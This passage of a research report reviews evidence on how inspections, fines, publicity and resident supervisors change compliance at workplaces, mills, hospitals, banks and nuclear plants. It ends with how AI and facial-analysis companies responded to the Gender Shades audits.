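In the draft, a press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. The reduction shrank with distance, to about 36% within 10 kilometres and around 30% within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Inspections prompted by serious accidents also became less common at nearby workplaces in the same sector, so employers were probably preventing injuries and not only preparing for inspections.

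The 73% estimate is probably too high. OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points. Johnson's equations compare the neighbours of workplaces on either side of the cut-off, whether or not OSHA issued a release. If the 73% is that simple difference, dividing it by 0.3 gives a fall of over 200% for each release, which is impossible. The design still gives good reason to think publicity improved compliance, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

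Johnson's best-known estimate is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The 2017 draft estimated at least 40, so the number depends heavily on the assumptions. In Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020), Johnson said that a press release is followed by about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles (50 kilometres). If each of those workplaces has 30% fewer violations, and an inspection cuts violations at one workplace by about 45%, the press release is equivalent to 311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or roughly 207 inspections. The draft cites earlier estimates that an inspection cuts violations by 28% to 48%, and using 28% would give 333.

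Press releases cannot replace inspections, though, because OSHA has nothing to publicise until an inspector finds serious violations. The comparison also does not show how each extra inspection might affect the owner's other sites. It does suggest that publicising the worst cases is a very cheap addition to an inspection programme.

### Why neighbouring employers responded

Inspections without a press release seem to have little effect on nearby firms. In the federal lottery, Johnson, Levine and Toffel could not detect any such effect from ordinary inspections, perhaps because the nearby firms never heard about them.

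Johnson considers three reasons why a press release might change behaviour at neighbouring workplaces. Managers may fear the same publicity, they may conclude that OSHA is stricter than they thought, or the story may bring safety to mind. To test the first, Johnson used state labour laws and local union membership to compare areas with strong and weak unions. Compliance improved only where unions were strong, whether or not the workplace itself had a union. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from workers, who might leave or demand higher pay for dangerous work.

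This is evidence for deterrence, broadly defined to include reputation. A simple reminder should also work on managers in weakly unionised counties. But workers who read about a dangerous plant nearby may point out similar hazards in their own, drawing the manager's attention to them before any costly dispute begins. Strongly unionised areas also differ in other ways, perhaps in how closely local papers cover employers. According to an American Economic Association summary, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could make press releases less effective in future.

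### Fines at paper mills

A study of water pollution, *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005), found an even wider response to fines. It followed 217 large US pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their own discharges every month, so Shimshack and Ward, unlike Johnson, could observe violations without an inspection.

In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the rate of violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Only a little over 2% of mills were in violation in an average month, so a two-thirds fall would take the rate to roughly 0.7%, a small change in absolute terms.

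Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. Regulators had wide discretion and punished few of the violations they knew about, so mills were unsure what would happen if they broke the limits. A fine showed all of them that the regulator was willing to act, and the fined mill learned only slightly more from it than its neighbours did.

An extra fine also had a far larger effect than an extra inspection, the opposite of what Gmeiner and Gmeiner found in mines. The reason may be that firms in each industry responded to the part of the threat they had been least sure of. Paper mills reported their own violations, so an inspection added little to the chance of detection, but the mills could not be sure the regulator would punish them. In mines, fines followed a published formula, but detection depended on an inspector visiting and finding the hazard. On this view, neither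 the frequency of inspections nor the severity of punishment matters more in general, and a regulator gains most by strengthening whichever part of the threat firms doubt.

Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect on the mills. This is hard to explain with the attention account, since a formal order should get managers' attention. It would be easier to explain if managers took these orders as a sign that no fine was coming.

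The data came from the mills' own reports, so the mills might have learned to hide pollution instead of reducing it. Shimshack and Ward compared compliance after a fine with and without an inspector present, and found no significant difference. Employees responsible for misreporting could also go to prison. However, a regulator may be more likely to fine a mill when its pollution is unusually high, in which case some of the later improvement could have been a return to normal.

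Shimshack and Ward's follow-up paper, *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (2007), found that enforcement also led mills to cut pollution further than the law required. Firms that over-comply may still be responding to the threat of a penalty, rather than taking the wider care that attention would produce. Discharges vary from month to month, partly by chance, so a mill that fears fines has good reason to keep a safety margin.

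### Deterrence through news

Forced correction and direct advice cannot explain a neighbouring firm's response, because no inspector has told that firm what to fix or ordered it to act. Deterrence theory predicts a response to news of a penalty more firmly than the attention account does. The responses at paper mills and near publicised workplaces are therefore the most direct support for deterrence so far, especially as orders without fines had no effect at the mills and press releases worked only where workers had some power.

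However, news can deter people only if they notice it. The mines had months of warning about the 2007 fines, through a published proposal and six public hearings, and showed no clear response. Workplaces near one named in the local paper did respond, even though the rules and fines had not changed. A story about a familiar employer may give managers better evidence of what could happen to them than a new schedule of fines does, or it may be harder to ignore. OSHA could test the role of the fine by randomly omitting its size from some press releases while still describing the hazards. If neighbouring firms improved just as much, fear of the fine would be a poor explanation, though fear of bad publicity could still explain the improvement.

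## Behaviour while inspectors are present

Most of the OSHA studies counted injuries in the months and years after a visit, so they provide little evidence about behaviour during the visit, when people know they may be watched. If an improvement ends when the inspector leaves, a regulator that wants lasting safety has to inspect often or keep inspectors on site.

### Patient deaths during hospital surveys

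US hospitals are a good place to study behaviour during inspections, because their assessors arrive unannounced and stay about a week. The Joint Commission, a private non-profit, surveys each hospital it accredits every 18 to 36 months. Its surveyors watch how staff control infections, manage medicines and keep records. Hospitals pay for accreditation, so a survey is technically an audit, but many rely on accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

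Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, studied Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They compared patients admitted during a survey week with those admitted in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

Of the 244,787 patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the 1.46 million admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for patient differences, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about 290 fewer deaths in the survey-week group. At major teaching hospitals, mortality was 5.93% in survey weeks and 6.41% in the surrounding weeks. The adjusted gap there was 0.38 points, about 6% of the usual rate.

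Both intervals come close to zero, and the one for teaching hospitals (0.03 to 0.74) includes the overall figure, so teaching hospitals may not have responded more than others. As a check, Barnett and his co-authors shuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times. The real fall in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the changes from the shuffled dates, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

Hospitals do not seem to have lowered their death rate by turning away the sickest patients. They admitted almost exactly as many patients in survey weeks as in an average surrounding week, and those patients had similar characteristics, reasons for admission, procedures and lengths of stay.

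Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in infections with the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*, in deaths after cardiac arrest in hospital, or in two standard measures of patient safety. According to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, the researchers thought that clinicians might have been more vigilant under observation. If staff had only performed the tasks that surveyors check, the safety measures should have improved, and overall deaths might not have changed much. As with the fall in strained backs after OSHA fines, the benefit went beyond what the inspectors were looking for. But some of the complications measured are fairly rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

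Deterrence could also explain the fall in deaths. A hospital that does badly in a survey can lose its accreditation and damage its reputation, and the paper describes the stakes as high, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds*. A nurse who thinks a surveyor may be nearby has a reason to check every chart carefully, including those the surveyor never opens. Barnett, quoted in Harvard Chan School's *Patients’ chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*, compared the effect to traffic slowing when drivers see a police officer. Drivers slow down mostly because they don't want a ticket, so the comparison suits deterrence at least as well as attention.

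The vigilance also differs from the attention account's usual example, in which managers fix a neglected hazard. In the hospitals, the extra care probably came from doctors and nurses, and it had no lasting effect. Barnett and his co-authors call the fall in mortality "reversible". Either attention or deterrence would explain why it faded, since staff are no longer reminded to take care once the surveyors leave, and a hospital that has just had a survey can usually expect at least 18 months without another.

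The Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to treat every week like survey week, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*. Hospitals may not be able to do this. Anupam Jena, a co-author of the study, called a survey "an enormous fire drill" in Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017). Staff may be able to keep up that level of effort only for a week, or only by putting off other work, and the study did not measure how the extra effort affected them.

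Accreditation as a whole might do more lasting good than a single survey week. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, counted 15 studies that found better clinical outcomes and five that found no benefit. Some of these studies compared hospitals by how well they met the standards, and well-run hospitals would probably have had fewer deaths anyway. National studies also disagree. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports fewer deaths from heart attack and stroke in South Korean hospitals after accreditation, though general improvements in treatment could have contributed. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* found no significant gains there and a possible rise in deaths.

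### When firms know the date

Hospital staff do not know which week the surveyors will come. People who do know the date can save their effort for it.

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether each county meets national limits on airborne particles. If a county fails, its factories face stricter permits and its government can lose federal money for highways. Many monitoring sites sample the air only one day in six, because daily sampling costs about twice as much. The EPA publishes the sampling dates before the year begins.

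Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to measure air pollution on days when the monitors were off. Near 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, roughly the usual difference between a weekday and a weekend. It stayed level across the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the sixth, when the monitors ran.

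Other causes are unlikely to follow this six-day calendar. Zou found no gap near sites that sampled every day, or near monitors for hazardous pollutants that had no legal limit. After 490 of the one-day-in-six sites closed, the gap around them disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the dates when the monitor would have run. The monitors had therefore made the air cleaner, but only one day in six. Averaging only the monitored days would understate pollution by about 1.3%.

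The gap was much larger when a bad reading would have mattered most. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and Zou detected no gap when pollution had been well below the limit. This is strong evidence of deterrence, because if monitoring had merely drawn a county's attention to air quality, the effect should have lasted into the next day.

Zou could not observe who was cutting emissions. The penalties fall on counties, and factories do not usually see last month's readings, so local governments may have coordinated some of the response. They were about 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. By Zou's estimate, this affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can explain only a small part of the gap. Counties with the largest gaps were more likely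 to have many wood-product manufacturers, which typically run at about 60% of capacity and can move production between days more easily than power stations.

More frequent monitoring seems to make this kind of timing harder. At sites that sampled one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance, perhaps because rearranging production twice a week is too much trouble. Zou cautions, however, that a gap did appear at some of these sites when no daily monitor was nearby. Continuous monitoring removes the unmonitored days. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of real-time air monitors in China, found that they increased enforcement against local firms and reduced pollution. But monitoring is continuous only if the monitor stays on, and Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, present evidence that monitors were shut down strategically.

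Much shorter notice can also reduce the number of violations inspectors find. Health inspectors in Los Angeles County visit restaurants unannounced, but a hotel or food court may contain several kitchens, and inspectors often check them all on the same day. Once an inspector has entered the first kitchen, staff in the others can guess that theirs will be inspected too. Makofske (2019), in *Inspection regimes and regulatory compliance*, compared those days with days when only one kitchen in the building was inspected. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations on the days with a single inspection, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind.

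Kitchen staff with an hour's warning can't replace a broken refrigerator, but they can cover food, wipe down surfaces and make sure everyone washes their hands. The true effect of a warning may be larger than these figures, because the first kitchen an inspector visits gets no warning even on a day with several inspections. In a building with two kitchens, that would roughly halve the measured gap. But an inspector with only one kitchen to check may look harder, which would make the measured gap too large. The finding is relevant to whether regulators should announce their visits, though it concerns hygiene that staff can improve in minutes.

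### Vigilance and performance

An improvement can be real even if it doesn't last. Patients admitted in survey weeks were less likely to die, the air near the monitors was cleaner on the sixth day, and diners probably got a safer lunch from the kitchen that had just covered its food. In each case, people did what the rules were meant to make them do, but harm follows when a regulator assumes that the day it saw was typical.

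Volkswagen's diesel cars were closer to a case of compliance purely for show. The company's software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running, so the reductions did not make the air cleaner on the road.

Researchers cannot use an inspector's findings to distinguish real vigilance from a show put on for the inspector, because the findings describe only what happened during the visit. They need measures that do not depend on the inspector's presence, such as Zou's satellite readings, deaths in the month after admission, or injury records. Workplaces in California had fewer compensation claims for at least five years after a random inspection, which a few days of good behaviour could not have produced. Physical changes such as machine guards probably account for much of the lasting improvement.

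This may also explain why the hospital effect was so brief. Much of a hospital's safety depends on staff doing hundreds of small things properly each day, and an inspector can't ensure that they keep doing so after the visit.

### Bank examiners

If a supervisor is always present, the firm has no unwatched days to exploit. For many years, US bank examiners mostly reviewed a bank's loans once a year, as of a particular date. Since the early 1990s they have paid more attention to how banks manage risk, and they now meet often with the managers of larger banks. Proposals for embedded evaluators at AI developers draw on this arrangement.

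Like OSHA's inspectors, bank supervisors spend the most time on firms that are large or in trouble, so simply comparing banks that get more and less supervision would be misleading. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using a historical accident. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, divides the country into 12 districts whose boundaries date from the 1910s, and each district's supervisors concentrate on their own largest banks. In 2014 the largest bank in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion could therefore be a top priority in St Louis but a low one in New York.

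In their 2019 draft, Hirtle and colleagues matched the largest banks in each district with similar banks in other districts that were not among the largest there. Where they had records of supervisors' time, the top-ranked banks received about twice as many hours. From 1991 to 2014, the share of loans that were bad was about 25% lower at these banks, though this result was only weakly significant. Their earnings were also about 40% less volatile. The differences were greatest around recessions. The top-ranked banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly.

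The largest bank in a district may differ from its match in ways the data do not capture. For example, it may have more loyal customers and therefore less need to take risks. The method also excludes the very largest banks, because no bank of similar size ranks low in another district. All the top-ranked banks in the comparison had assets below $100 billion, so the results may not apply to the banks that get the most supervision.

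In the system that Hirtle and colleagues describe, bank examiners most often issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential notice that directs the bank's management and board to deal with a problem, usually by a set date. A stronger version calls for immediate attention. The bank typically draws up a plan, and supervisors approve it and track progress. If the bank is too slow, supervisors can issue a public enforcement order, impose fines, or restrict the bank's growth, dividends, share buybacks and mergers. They also give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (the least concern) to 5, and a downgrade can limit what the bank may do.

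OSHA does almost the reverse, starting with a proposed fine and a posted citation. A confidential notice cannot damage a bank's reputation, at least at first, so its immediate effect must come from showing the problem to people with the authority to spend money. Ocasio's theory suggests that directing their attention this way matters a great deal. But the directors also know that the bank may be penalised if they ignore the notice, and being barred from a merger could cost it far more than most fines.

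The profit figures fit the attention account somewhat better. Banks that gave up profitable risks only because they feared sanctions should have earned less, whereas banks that had neglected their risk controls could have become safer while losing little profit. Hirtle and her co-authors suggest that supervisors may strengthen the position of risk managers inside the bank, counter the pressure for short-term profit, or pass on good practice from other banks, which would be learning rather than attention. Their method cannot show which explanation is right, and noise in the data could easily hide a small loss of profit.

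### When the supervisors left

In 1983 one part of the US lost most of its supervisors of savings and loan associations (S&Ls) almost overnight. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied what happened to the S&Ls those supervisors had overseen. S&Ls mainly made home loans, but Congress had recently allowed them to put more money into commercial property and land development, which were riskier.

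The office responsible for savings and loans (S&Ls) in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving, and most of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. This left two field supervisors to watch almost 500 S&Ls. A separate federal staff carried out examinations, which also became fewer and shorter. Scrutiny took about two years to return to normal.

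In their 2018 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered S&Ls in the district with those elsewhere, which were subject to the same federal rules throughout. Risky property investments, as a share of total assets, rose on average by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, and the difference exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. The average S&L's net worth at the time was about 3.5% of its assets, so modest losses on the extra investments could have made many S&Ls insolvent. S&Ls in the district also grew faster and were more likely to fail, and their failures cost the public insurance fund more.

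Early in 1986 the other districts agreed to send 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week effort. Risky lending stopped rising when they arrived.

Kandrac and Schlusche got nearly the same result when they left out Texas, where an oil-driven property boom might have led lenders to make the same loans under any supervisor. S&Ls in Arkansas, which had little oil, also took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which had a different supervisor. Commercial banks in the affected district, which could make similar loans but answered to other authorities, showed no such pattern. These checks make the property boom a poor explanation, though the evidence still comes from a single event in one region.

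Deterrence explains this episode better than attention does. The S&Ls moved into new kinds of lending and used accounting tricks to make their capital look healthier, which goes beyond forgetting about an old hazard. The supervisors who arrived in 1986 also brought real consequences. Enforcement actions rose 76% over the previous year, and staff referred more than 500 matters to prosecutors.

Kandrac and Schlusche found no difference between weak and strong S&Ls in how much extra risk they took when supervision stopped. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that supervision had been holding back deliberate gambling. An owner with little capital left has the most to gain from a gamble, because the deposit insurer bears most of the loss, so the weakest S&Ls should have taken the most extra risk. Some managers may just have drifted into fashionable lending with nobody around to question it.

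Kandrac and Schlusche also cite research in which banks put off corrections until stricter supervisors arrived. If so, banks' behaviour depends on how a supervisor is likely to react as well as on whether one is present.

Federal Reserve economists wrote both bank studies, so they were evaluating their own institution's work or work much like it. The first study compares more hours of supervision with fewer, and the second compares ordinary supervision with almost none. Neither compares permanent supervision with occasional visits, so it remains unclear whether a permanent examiner achieves more than the same number of hours spread over separate visits. Constant presence could also have drawbacks, since managers may get used to an examiner and the examiner may come to adopt their views.

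### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further than the bank supervisors by stationing inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. It began this in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Most sites have at least two resident inspectors, who have an office at the plant and can go wherever they need to. They watch tests and repairs, follow up problems and check the control room, while specialists visit for more technical inspections. A serious finding leads to extra inspections, and the NRC can fine the plant or order it to shut down. The agency generally moves resident inspectors after seven years at most, so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

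NRC rules also forbid plant staff to warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. The rule would hardly be necessary if having a permanent inspector stopped staff from behaving differently when watched. Two people cannot watch a whole power station, so any one maintenance crew still sees an inspector only occasionally.

The effect of the resident inspector programme is very hard to measure because every operating plant has resident inspectors, which leaves no comparison group. US plants became safer in the decades after Three Mile Island, but they also got new rules, better training and an industry body that reviewed their performance, and any of these could have helped.

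The best-known failure happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors worked at the site. This case shows that a serious hazard can go neglected at a plant with resident inspectors, but one case cannot show how many other problems they have caught or prevented.

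## What managers say about inspections and penalties

Injury records and pollution readings show what firms did after an inspection or a fine, but researchers have to infer why. In surveys and interviews, researchers ask managers directly what they notice, fear and remember. Managers can forget, guess or try to make themselves look good, so their answers need checking against other evidence.

### Fear of sanctions in Australian nursing homes

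Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes for *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991). The federal government had recently introduced 31 standards of care, after scandals in which homes left residents undernourished or lying for hours in wet sheets. The homes were small, with about 40 employees on average, and the chief executive, called the director of nursing, controlled nearly everything. This made them a good place to test deterrence theory, because a director who feared a penalty could do something about it.

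To measure certainty, interviewers asked each director to suppose that the home kept failing six standards, and to estimate the percentage chance that the government would find out. They then asked for the chance of each possible sanction if the home did not fix the problems within a year. To measure severity, they gave a stop on federal funding for new residents a score of 10 and asked directors to score the other sanctions against it. The typical director thought losing the home's licence was eight times as bad as this benchmark, losing all federal funding five times as bad, and a prosecution with a $2,000 fine half as bad.

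Braithwaite and Makkai combined the answers in the way deterrence theory suggests:

expected cost = sum of (chance of detection × chance of sanction × severity)

On average, directors put the chance of federal detection at 76% and the chance of then losing all federal funding at 42%. Multiplying these by the typical severity score of 5 puts that threat at about 1.6 times the benchmark (0.76 × 0.42 × 5). The full sum covered three possible federal sanctions and two possible state sanctions.

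Directors who perceived a greater total threat from sanctions did not run more compliant homes. Total threat had a correlation of −0.01 with inspectors' ratings of the home and 0.02 with the director's own ratings. Of 17 measures of threat, only the perceived chance of detection by the state government was significantly related to compliance. The correlation was about 0.1, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in compliance between homes. About one significant result in 17 would be expected by chance. The relationship mostly held up when Braithwaite and Makkai allowed for other differences between homes, but it disappeared when they included every sanction at once.

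The researchers then looked for managers on whom deterrence might work better. Deterrence was no stronger for directors who owned their homes, had thought about the legal consequences, were unemotional, or believed less in the standards. Splitting the standards by how much they cost to meet did not reveal a stronger effect either. Excluding the results for state detection, five of 174 were significant, again about what chance would produce.

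The measures were rough, however, and some directors admitted they were guessing. Multiplying three guesses could easily hide a weak effect. The interviews also took place after the inspection, when directors whose homes had just been caught breaking a standard had good reason to think detection likely. This would mask any tendency for fearful directors to comply.

This kind of survey can detect only the effect of differences in fear between managers. If nearly all managers expect punishment, the threat could make every home comply without producing a correlation between fear and compliance. Braithwaite and Makkai's fieldwork suggested that directors overestimated the likelihood of detection and punishment. The strongest predictor of compliance was the state a home was in, and South Australia, where the state government did no enforcement of its own, had the worst record. Inspectors there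 may have judged homes more strictly. But enforcement could also affect compliance across a whole state, which comparing individual managers would miss.

### Remembering other firms' penalties

Deterrence theory also assumes that managers hear about penalties against other firms. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) tested this in the United States in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*. They picked eight serious pollution cases that the EPA had announced in 2000, then telephoned 233 facilities in the same industries and areas. About 70% of the facilities had fewer than 100 employees.

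Only 42% of the managers recognised the case from their own industry, but 89% could recall at least one fine against some company, and 31% remembered someone going to prison. Most firms had therefore heard about enforcement, but only vaguely. The typical manager could recall eight company fines anywhere in the country over the previous year or two, while regulators fined 31 companies in Louisiana alone in a single year. Managers who guessed the fine in their industry's case usually guessed too low, by a factor of about ten. Even among those who had heard of the case, 59% guessed too low.

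Despite this, 63% said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had led them to act at some point. They most often reviewed their environmental programme (57% of all facilities), but 32% said they had installed new equipment. The question covered any penalty at any time, and Thornton and colleagues guess that only 10% to 20% of firms responded to the particular case in their industry.

Firms whose managers could describe more specific cases were more likely to have acted. Each case, up to a maximum of two, multiplied the odds by about 2.7. Firms whose managers thought detection and a fine more likely, or expected larger fines, were no more likely to have acted. Firms whose managers thought penalties could close a plant were more likely to have acted, but this result depended on the electroplating firms in the sample.

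Thornton and colleagues suggest that penalties against other firms mainly remind and reassure firms that already mean to comply. A rival's fine reminds managers to check whether their own filters and procedures still work, and reassures them that competitors who cut costs by polluting will not get away with it. Thornton and colleagues cite Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War. He thought that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would comply as long as the 5% were caught and punished.

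The reminder is similar to the attention account, except that it comes from news instead of an inspection. Reassurance is a different mechanism. It depends on penalties, because a firm that sees others break the rules unpunished may stop complying, but the firm doesn't have to fear punishment or have neglected a hazard.

The severity of a penalty may still affect how well it serves as a reminder, because managers mostly remembered dramatic cases. Among those who gave an amount for a fine they recalled, 43% cited $1 million or more. When Thornton and colleagues checked 40 EPA press releases about penalties, they found that only ten had received wide coverage, which apparently required a fine above $4 million or a prison sentence of more than 41 months. Large fines may therefore influence other firms mainly through news coverage.

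The evidence for reassurance is weaker. When interviewers told managers the actual penalty in their industry's case, 85% called it reasonable, and most of those who objected thought it was too lenient. This shows that managers approve of punishing polluters, but not that they would have complied less if polluters had gone unpunished.

### Small electroplaters and large chemical companies

The same researchers interviewed 34 companies at greater length for *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004). Half were electroplaters, which coat metal parts, and their median size was 32 employees. The others were chemical companies, some with tens of thousands of employees. Interviewers first asked managers to explain their most important environmental improvements, without mentioning penalties, and later asked about penalties directly.

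| Managers' answers | Electroplaters (17) | Chemical companies with under 1,000 employees (9) | Larger chemical companies (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a past penalty against their own firm as a reason for an improvement | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Named a penalty against another firm as a reason | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| When asked directly, said that penalties against others motivated them | 1 called them a powerful motive, 11 relatively unimportant | 6 | 1 |

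The small firms were nevertheless afraid of the law. About 90% of electroplaters said that the threat of fines and jail was a powerful motive in their industry, and 60% saw a choice between complying and closing down. They rarely calculated the odds of getting caught. They assumed that a firm that broke the rules would eventually be punished, and treated each new regulation as something they had to obey. Gunningham and colleagues call this "implicit general deterrence", meaning a threat that comes from a long history of enforcement rather than from any particular case.

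The belief that resistance is futile was more realistic for electroplaters than it would be for the average workplace under OSHA. Every electroplater in the sample had at least one inspection a year from some authority, and eight of the 17 mentioned past violations, penalties or threats of closure. A firm that expects an OSHA visit once in a century has much less reason to believe this, though its manager may still do so.

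Large chemical companies treated the law as a minimum and worried more about their reputation. A fine was usually too small to matter to them, but the publicity could alarm customers and turn neighbours against the plant, making it harder to get permission to expand. Smaller firms seldom worried about this because few people outside the trade had heard of them. Most of the large companies' motives still count as deterrence in the broad sense.

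The contrast was similar for inspections, which more than a third of electroplaters gave as a reason for specific improvements, compared with one of the 17 chemical companies. This partly fits the Pennsylvania injury records, which do not depend on what managers choose to admit. OSHA penalties had no effect on injuries at the largest workplaces, but they had no effect at the smallest either.

Some electroplaters also described overlooking changes that would save them money, as the attention account predicts. One firm cooled its tanks with water that it then poured into the sewer, at a cost of $2,000 to $3,000 a month. After regulators made the firm change its methods, it installed a cooling tower and the bill fell to $126. The owner of a one-person shop began reusing chemicals from his rinse water and said he probably would not have done so without the regulations. But another electroplater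 spent over $1 million on upgrades in two years, and several said that environmental improvements cost far more than they saved.

### Single penalties and combined measures

Managers described rules, inspections, penalties and publicity as parts of one pressure, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. Reviewers have tried to do so by pooling studies of corporate offending. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is a systematic review, and *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) is a journal version by largely the same team. *What Works?* combined 80 estimates from 58 studies and sorted them into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of measures.

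Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, though the result varied with the type of study and estimate. New laws and punishment had no significant effect on their own. Schell-Busey and colleagues liken the approach they recommend to responsive regulation, in which a regulator starts with warnings and repeat visits and moves up to heavier penalties if a firm does not respond. Because this approach uses penalties to back up persuasion, its success would not show how much either would achieve alone.

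The review is a weak basis for firm conclusions about safety inspections. Corporate crime includes many offences that have little in common with an unguarded machine press, and a non-significant result may only reflect a shortage of good studies. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) praised the team's diligence but noted limits in the evidence for most of its tests. Braithwaite had long advocated responsive regulation, so he was not a neutral judge. The research organisation 3ie, which appraises reviews, has high confidence in the 2014 report by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in the 2016 article by Schell-Busey and colleagues.

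### How far to trust the answers

Managers have an obvious reason to emphasise duty over fear when they explain why they comply. Almost half of those Gunningham and colleagues interviewed said they complied because it was right. Most electroplaters said that if enforcement stopped, their industry's performance would decline but their own would not. Some were probably too generous about themselves. Their answers could be true if only conscientious firms had agreed to talk, but electroplaters in Washington state who refused an interview had compliance records about as good as those who accepted. One manager admitted that before spending $80,000 or $90,000, he would look at what other firms were doing.

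Managers can also overlook a threat that has shaped their decisions. One chemical company manager credited her firm's improvements to its ethics and a voluntary industry programme, but federal rules had influenced each improvement she named. Another manager said he had seen no authority figure in three years, then mentioned that an official from the sewer authority visited about once a month. The interviews therefore cannot show that duty matters more than enforcement. They also probably understate the effect of penalties against other firms. No chemical company named a penalty against another firm as a reason for an improvement until asked, yet Shimshack and Ward found that after one paper mill was fined, other mills in the state committed far fewer violations.

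The survey may overstate how much firms respond to penalties, because managers make their firm look responsible when they say it learned from a rival's mistake. Thornton and colleagues doubt that this inflated their results, arguing that the most common response was only to check existing systems, but their own figures do not support this. About 65% of firms reported some action and 35% had changed how they monitored things, so at most 30% could have done nothing beyond a review. In the longer interviews, most electroplaters said that they might look at their own operations after hearing of a penalty but very seldom changed anything. Together, the survey and interviews give stronger support to the claim that penalties prompt managers to check their operations than to the claim that penalties often lead to new equipment.

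Managers may also remember cases because they acted on them. A manager who once replaced a tank because of a rival's fine has good reason to remember that fine. A manager with a keen interest in environmental matters would probably remember more cases and make more improvements, even if neither caused the other.

Managers' claims not to know the size of fines are easier to believe than their accounts of their motives, because they gain little by pretending not to know. They may still respond to the size of a fine when they have to think about it. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* presented environmental managers at US firms with hypothetical choices and found that they were equally sensitive to the size and likelihood of a fine, as deterrence theory predicts for a risk-neutral firm. But the managers were given these figures and had to consider them. In ordinary work, few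 managers seem to know the figures or look for them, so a higher fine may change little until something brings it to their attention.

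## How AI developers have responded to outside examination

No researcher has chosen at random which AI developers to examine, or compared developers that paid a fine with similar ones that did not. The evidence consists of case reports, most of them written by the developer or its examiner. The examiners had almost no power to punish, so fines can explain little of what the developers did.

### Companies named in a facial-analysis audit

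The nearest thing to a comparison group comes from audits of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, an older part of the industry. In early 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, in which they named three companies whose programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 on those three companies and two that the first audit had left out. They published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

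| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. The auditors had sent them the results before publication, so they had some time to prepare a response. No regulator had set a limit on such errors, and the main threat was bad publicity and lost customers.

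Amazon and Kairos could have read the same audit, yet in August 2018 their error rates were about as high as the named companies' had been before it. This suggests that a company responds more to a finding about its own product than to one about a rival's. Attention and deterrence can both explain this. Engineers are more likely to investigate a fault found in their own product, and a company the audit did not name has less damage to its reputation to repair.

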